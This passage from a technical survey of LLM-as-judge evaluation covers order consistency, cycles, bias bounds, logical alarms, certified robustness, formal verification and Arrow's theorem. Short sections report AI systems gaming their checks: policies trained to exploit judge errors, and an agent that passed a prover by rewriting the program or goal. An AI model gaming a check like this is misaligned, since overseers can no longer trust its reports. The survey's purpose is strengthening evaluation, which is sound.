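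One study tested six small judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 graded student essays. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's reversed verdicts acted as ties, and it was consistent on enough of the pairs with large differences in readability to produce a reasonable ranking.

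Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the correlation between order consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.56 for all pairs, 0.25 for the closest quarter of pairs and 0.90 for the most distant quarter. Only the last correlation was statistically significant, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in the other two cases. No judge produced a strict cycle.

The result depends on having texts of widely varying quality and on measuring success by rank correlation, which hardly changes when two neighbours in the ranking swap places. On a leaderboard of leading models, most pairs are close, and people want to know the order of neighbours.

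### Matching the measure to the use

Order consistency on pairs of answers far apart in quality is the most useful of these measures for choosing a judge to rank systems of varied quality. A developer can create such pairs without human labels by pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one, as in the easy version of SAGE. When the systems are close in quality, the developer should also run every comparison in both orders and check whether the ranking changes with the baseline.

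When a judge scores each answer separately, the order of the answers cannot affect the scores, and the resulting rankings are always transitive. The relevant test is scoring the same answer repeatedly at the temperature the developer will use. This test will not detect a judge that overrates everything by 23 points. That error doesn't change a ranking, but it matters when answers must reach a fixed score to pass, and finding it requires human scores. Agreement between a judge's scores and its choices between answers matters mainly to developers who use both, and they should count ties separately from contradictions.

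Training often relies on close pairs, because the judge compares several answers from the same model. The hard version of SAGE resembles this use, and even the most consistent judge tested on it changed its verdict on a quarter of pairs. Developers can run the judge on both orders of each pair and discard the pairs on which the verdict changes, but this keeps the errors that the judge makes in both orders, and training can teach the model to exploit them. Developers can test for a known bias by changing a feature that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes, as Zheng and colleagues did when they padded answers with reworded lists. They still need human labels on close pairs to find biases that nobody has thought to test.

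## Proving that a judge is consistent: results and obstacles

Consistency tests find contradictions only among the verdicts a developer collects. A proof could also cover verdicts the judge has not yet given. Some of these proofs are easy, but they depend on how the developer combines the verdicts, so they hold even when the judge is wrong.

### Guarantees by construction

A developer can cancel a judge's preference for a position by averaging over both orders. If $m(A,B)$ is the margin for the first answer when A comes first, and $m(B,A)$ the margin when B comes first, the preference for A is

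$$d(A,B) = \frac{m(A,B) - m(B,A)}{2}$$

Swapping A and B gives $(m(B,A) - m(A,B))/2$, which is $-d(A,B)$. The same answer therefore wins in either order, even if the judge strongly favours one position. If the margins vary between calls, the developer has to save one pair of margins and reuse it.

Even after averaging the two orders, the judge could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by one point each. Scoring every answer once and sorting by score prevents such cycles because the scores are numbers, so if $s_A > s_B$ and $s_B > s_C$, then $s_A > s_C$.

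Neither guarantee rules out a judge that always prefers the longer answer, even when that answer is wrong and the shorter one is correct.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model also produces a transitive ranking, even when the judge's verdicts contain many cycles. The ranking can hide these contradictions, so a developer who uses it should report how many verdicts conflict with it.

### Guarantees from random samples

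When a judge compares answers in pairs, a developer can check a random sample of triples for cycles. If the true rate of cycles is 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent triples is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A developer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, finding no cycles in $n$ triples gives a 95% upper bound of roughly $3/n$ on the rate.

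A low rate can still allow many cycles. Twenty models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions form 917,700 triples, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 918 cycles. The check also takes many judge calls. Each triple contains three pairs, so testing 3,000 triples in both orders takes 18,000 calls, and lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 180,000.

Many judges would fail to reach even the 0.1% bound. GPT-4-Turbo's lowest measured cycle rate was 0.2%, which would produce about six cycles in 3,000 triples and give an upper bound of about 0.4%.

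The bound applies only to the version of the judge the developer tested and to triples drawn in the same way. A sample of answers from models of very different ability is weak evidence of how consistently the judge compares answers from closely matched ones. The triples must also be independent, so 3,000 triples from ten questions are not enough.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a guarantee that limits how much a judge's scores change when someone edits an answer in a way that should not matter, such as reformatting it. The method needs no human labels and covers every item, whereas selective evaluation needs a calibration set and leaves some items undecided.

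Let $D$ be a fixed set of prompts and answers, and $f(D)$ the list of scores that the judge gives them. A neighbour $D'$ is the same set with one answer edited. The judge's average sensitivity is the root-mean-square change in the scores over random edits:

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(D) - f(D')\rVert^2}$$

The method adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score, which gives a new list $M(D)$. The developer chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the guarantee is

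$$P\bigl(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\bigr) \le \delta$$

With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, an edit will change the scores by more than half a point at most 1% of the time. For $d$ scores, the theorem states that this holds if $\tau > \Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}$ and

$$\sigma \le \frac{\tau - \Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}}{\sqrt{2\left(d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)} + 2\ln(2/\delta)\right)}}$$

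The proof divides the tolerance between the edit and the noise. By Markov's inequality, the edit alone changes the scores by more than $\Delta^*\sqrt{2/\delta}$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. The limit on $\sigma$ keeps the probability that the noise exceeds the rest of the tolerance to at most $\delta/2$.

Adding noise is an idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person is in the data. Differential privacy requires a minimum amount of noise to hide each person's contribution. The theorem for judges instead sets a maximum, so its guarantee also holds with no noise, and is then stronger, because the effect of the edit alone exceeds the tolerance with a probability below $\delta/2$.

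### What shrinking the scores does

Since the noise does not produce the guarantee, the judge must be made less sensitive in some other way. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and one edit in ten changes a score by one point. Its average sensitivity is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. With a failure probability of 1%, the theorem would require a tolerance above $0.32 \times \sqrt{200}$, or about 4.5 points, but two scores on this scale can differ by at most 4.

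Feuer and colleagues therefore shrink the scores towards a central value $\mu$ before adding noise, using $g(x) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a centre of 3, the scores change as follows:

| | Original scores | Shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the scale | 1 to 5 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| Change caused by an edit | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| Gap between an excellent answer and an average one | 2 points | 0.2 points |

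The theorem now holds with a tolerance of 0.5. For 500 scores, it allows noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.0015 points, which is negligible. But the scale is only 0.4 points wide, so no edit to one answer could change its score by 0.5, even if the judge scored answers at random. Shrinking reduces real differences as much as bias and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a judge that ranked a long answer above a better short one still does.

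They tested the method on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries, with GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as judges. The correlation between the adjusted scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and it exceeded 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. The abstract gives a tolerance of 0.5, but the experimental set-up gives 0.05.

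The original rankings contained the bias, so a high correlation with them does not show that the method removed it. If every score shrinks towards the same centre by the same factor, the shrinking does not affect the correlation, and any loss comes from the noise. In that case, leaving out the noise would raise the correlation to 100% without changing the guarantee.

One of the two biases they targeted, "schematic" bias, also does not fit the theorem. It is the part of a judge's overall score that its scores on separate criteria cannot explain. They calculate it as $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of variation that the criteria explain. Schematic bias ranges from 10% for the DeepSeek judge to 74% for GPT-4o mini. A high value is a useful warning that a judge may be ignoring its instructions, but it does not measure how much a score changes after an edit.

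The average sensitivity is still worth measuring if the developer compares it with the spread of scores between answers. In the example, an edit changes a score by half the gap between an excellent answer and an average one, both before and after shrinking the scores. Guarantees about decisions also avoid this problem. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for choosing which verdicts to automate, and its certificates stay the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

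### Logical checks that need no labels

Disagreement between judges can prove that at least one of them is wrong. If two judges give different verdicts on 20% of items, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so one of them is wrong on at least 10%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this into an alarm that goes off when no possible set of correct answers would let every judge meet a required accuracy.

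The example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, with GPT-4 and a group of human graders as the two judges:

| | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Human graders | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose that, for each label, GPT-4 and the human graders must both be right on more than two thirds of the items where that label is correct. GPT-4 chose B ten times, so B can be correct on at most 14 items. The human graders chose A four times and a tie three times, so A can be correct on at most five items and a tie on at most four. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 items, so at least one judge must fail the requirement.

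Corrada-Emmanuel reports the stronger result that the two judges cannot both exceed 50% accuracy on every label. The counts do not support this. If the correct label is A for six items, B for 15 and a tie for four, both judges can be right on at least two thirds of the items with each label. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) gives a threshold of 46% for 25 MT-Bench comparisons, which would be wrong for the same reason if the counts are the same.

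When the calculation is correct, the alarm has no false positives, although it cannot identify which judge is wrong. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applied an earlier version to Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo as they checked another model's arithmetic. The main weakness is that judges that make the same mistakes never trigger the alarm. Since LLM judges on a panel share many of their errors, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that they are accurate.

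### Certified robustness and formal verification

Certified robustness guarantees that a verdict will not change if someone alters up to a certain number of words. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a way to provide this guarantee for GPT-3.5 without access to the model's internals. The method makes 1,000 versions of a text by removing random words and filling the gaps with similar ones. The model classifies each version, and the method returns the most common verdict.

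Suppose a text has 20 words, each version keeps five of them, and an attacker changes two. The chance that neither changed word is among the five is $(15 \times 14)/(20 \times 19)$, or 55%. The attack doesn't affect those versions, so it can shift a verdict's share of the votes by at most 45 percentage points. If there are two possible verdicts, the attack therefore cannot overturn one with more than 95% of the votes. The method uses exact binomial bounds to account for the limited number of versions.

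On average, the method certified verdicts against 1.2 changed words for mathematics problems, 1.6 for film reviews and 3.5 for news articles. These guarantees are narrow because a language model first trims each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers only the trimmed text. The proof also assumes that the replacement words depend only on the words that remain, but the method uses synonyms of the removed words, so the reported figures may be too high.

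For an LLM judge, 1,000 calls per verdict would be expensive, and a rewritten essay differs from the original by far more than three words. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how random noise can certify a classifier within a certain distance of an input vector, but that distance does not show which rewordings of a text the certificate covers.

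Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, without sampling. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach, which calculates the range of possible values after each layer of a network. These ranges can quickly become too wide. For example, if $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, then $(x+y)+(x-y)$ equals $2x$ and lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that calculates the range of each bracket separately and adds the two gets −4 to 4.

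A verifier can reach a definite answer by splitting the region into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Memory also limits which networks can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two processors and tested it on fully connected networks and image classifiers, which are much smaller than current LLM judges.

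*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit of formal verifiers at models with roughly 10 million parameters. On larger models, they run out of time or produce ranges too wide to be useful. Even a small judge with 7 billion parameters is about 700 times that size.

Developers could instead train a model whose output provably changes little when its input changes slightly. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change relative to a change in its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a language model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

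### No formal definition of "same meaning"

Even with a much faster verifier, a developer would still have to specify which texts should receive the same verdict. No formula determines whether two texts mean the same thing, so researchers rely on people. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that judges used to decide whether an AI agent had behaved safely. They used a rewrite only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six properties, including the policy's scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed.

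They also ran identical prompts several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the rate of change under rewrites. The table shows the changes from identical reruns and the additional changes caused by rewrites, in percentage points.

| Judge | Identical reruns | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
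| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Rewording the policy changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five, no more than random variation did, though that variation was considerable. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, however, 59% of its verdicts changed, all from unsafe to safe. This second test is needed to show that a judge is not ignoring the policy, because one that gave every agent the same verdict would pass the first.

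Edits to the answers raise the same problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge it tested, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. Rewriting answers in an angry tone left only 9% of GPT-5.6's verdicts unchanged when it ran without reasoning, and the figure was the same for items whose edits had been audited. The paper treats this as bias, but whether an edit preserves everything relevant depends on the judging criteria. A company evaluating customer-service replies, for example, might want its judge to penalise an angry tone.

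A developer can still get a guarantee for edits that are easy to define. If a program removes all formatting before the judge sees an answer, two answers that differ only in formatting become identical inputs, but the judge can no longer reward formatting that helps the reader. For other edits, people can certify a set of rewrites, and a random sample from that set gives an upper bound on how often the verdict changes.

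### Too many possible inputs

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier which can only query a model may have to try every input in the worst case, because a violation could occur on the one it has not tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of only 20 tokens. Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a mathematical machine that is easier to analyse, but their construction covers only one-layer transformers.

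A developer can check consistency completely on a fixed benchmark. Saving all 19,500 verdicts of the SAGE test and finding no contradictions among them proves consistency for the whole benchmark. The proof does not cover a new answer, which adds 12 verdicts to the six-answer set for its question.

### When cycles are legitimate

Verdicts can form a cycle even when nobody has made a mistake. Combining transitive verdicts from several questions can produce a cycle, and so can combining the preferences of several raters, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If three raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a judge that correctly predicts the majority on every pair will produce a cycle. If the answers instead rank in these three orders for accuracy, clarity and completeness, a single judge that picks the answer in each pair that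 is better on most criteria will also produce a cycle.

Such cycles may not be rare. If three raters each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, would produce one. Real raters agree more than random ones would, but close answers and conflicting criteria make cycles more likely.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can fully solve this problem. His theorem concerns rules that combine several raters' rankings of at least three answers and meet four conditions:

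- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The combined ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every rater prefers A to B, the combined ranking places A above B.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders those two answers.

Arrow showed that every rule that meets all four conditions makes one rater a dictator. Whenever that rater prefers one answer to another, the combined ranking places the preferred answer higher, regardless of the other raters.

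A panel that always produces a transitive ranking without a dictator must therefore give up one of the other conditions, and many rules violate the last. Suppose an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six. If the developer removes C and gives one point for each first place, A wins by three to two, although no rater has changed their ranking of A and B.

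Averaging numerical scores avoids Arrow's result because scores contain more information than rankings. The averages always give a transitive ranking, and the order of A and B does not depend on C. But averaging assumes that a point means the same thing for every rater. A rater who uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 will have more influence than one who gives only sixes and sevens.

A developer who wants to respect majorities can accept a weaker guarantee, in which answers that form a cycle share a rank. When no pair is tied, the developer can always sort the answers into groups so that every answer in a higher group beats every answer in a lower one. In Condorcet's example, all three answers share first place. Sharing ranks leaves some answers unranked relative to each other, but it avoids imposing an order that the raters' preferences don't support.

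### When the judge or the outputs change

A proof or sampling bound for one version of a judge does not apply to the next, and even an unchanged judge can become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes RULERS, a system that keeps its criteria in fixed, numbered versions and requires the judge to cite evidence for each score. Fixing the versions prevents unnoticed changes to the criteria, but not to the judge's underlying model.

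A new policy can also invalidate earlier results. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second safety policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least to the most sensitive to rewording among the four smaller judges. The developer can keep using a saved copy of an open model, or rerun a fixed set of consistency tests after every update, which provides a bound for the new version but requires new calls.

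Sampling bounds also fail when a system optimises its outputs for the judge's approval, because those outputs are no longer random samples from the distribution the developer tested.

### Replacing parts of the judge with deterministic checks

A developer can guarantee some properties regardless of the judge by checking them with ordinary software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose changes to another model's instructions. The system applies a change only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and an LLM judge approves it, so the judge cannot approve a change that fails a check and have it applied. The system then keeps the change only if the measured pass rate does not fall.

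Rewriting the judge's instructions brought less benefit. In a six-round test on code-quality ratings, agreement with the reference labels stopped improving, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output. The evidence is limited because the test used only 54 code repositories, and a language model supplied the reference labels for 39 of them.

Mechanical checks can be wrong too. One of Wahi's checks compared a passage extracted from a contract with a reference passage, and required at least half of the words that appeared in either to appear in both. It would always fail an 18-word extract from a 40-word reference passage, because the overlap is only 45%, but a human reader might accept the extract if the other 22 words were standard legal phrases.

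*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) divides the work between a language model and a theorem prover. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a trip for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The language model extracts the costs and dates and translates the request into logical rules. The prover then confirms that the $750 total is within the budget and that the hotel booking breaks the rule about the start date.

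They tested this on records from seven AI agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table shows average accuracy across the agents.

| | Judge alone | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following user constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Detecting deception | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

These gains are large, but the reference labels came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so they may contain errors that the judge shares. Formal proof is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement over Python. Once the model has extracted the facts from a record, there is only one case to check, and a correct Python program would reach the same conclusion as the prover. Breaking the task into simple factual questions probably matters more.

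The proof covers only the step from the extracted facts to the verdict. If the model misreads the arrival date as 15 March, the prover will validly conclude from the wrong date that the booking follows the rules. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from extracting facts and translating the request.

A prover can also verify the wrong statement. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested an AI agent that could write both a formal version of a program and its proof. In 57% of the unsound proofs, the agent had rewritten the program. In 35%, it had restated the goal with invented helper functions, and in 8% it had relied on an explicit assumption. The prover accepted these proofs because they were valid for the altered program or goal. A person or a separate program has to check that the formal statement matches the original task.

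Deterministic checks work best for exact requirements, such as a budget, a file format or whether code passes its tests. Researchers are also trying them on less exact criteria. *ExecRubrics* (2026) had language models turn written criteria into scoring programs that run without an LLM. The best programs matched human preferences better than a judge given written criteria on all three benchmarks, which covered health advice, the quality of arguments and general chatbot answers. Such a program gives the same text the same score every time, and its scores always produce a transitive ranking. A program that only counts words is just as consistent, so developers still have to compare the scores with human labels.
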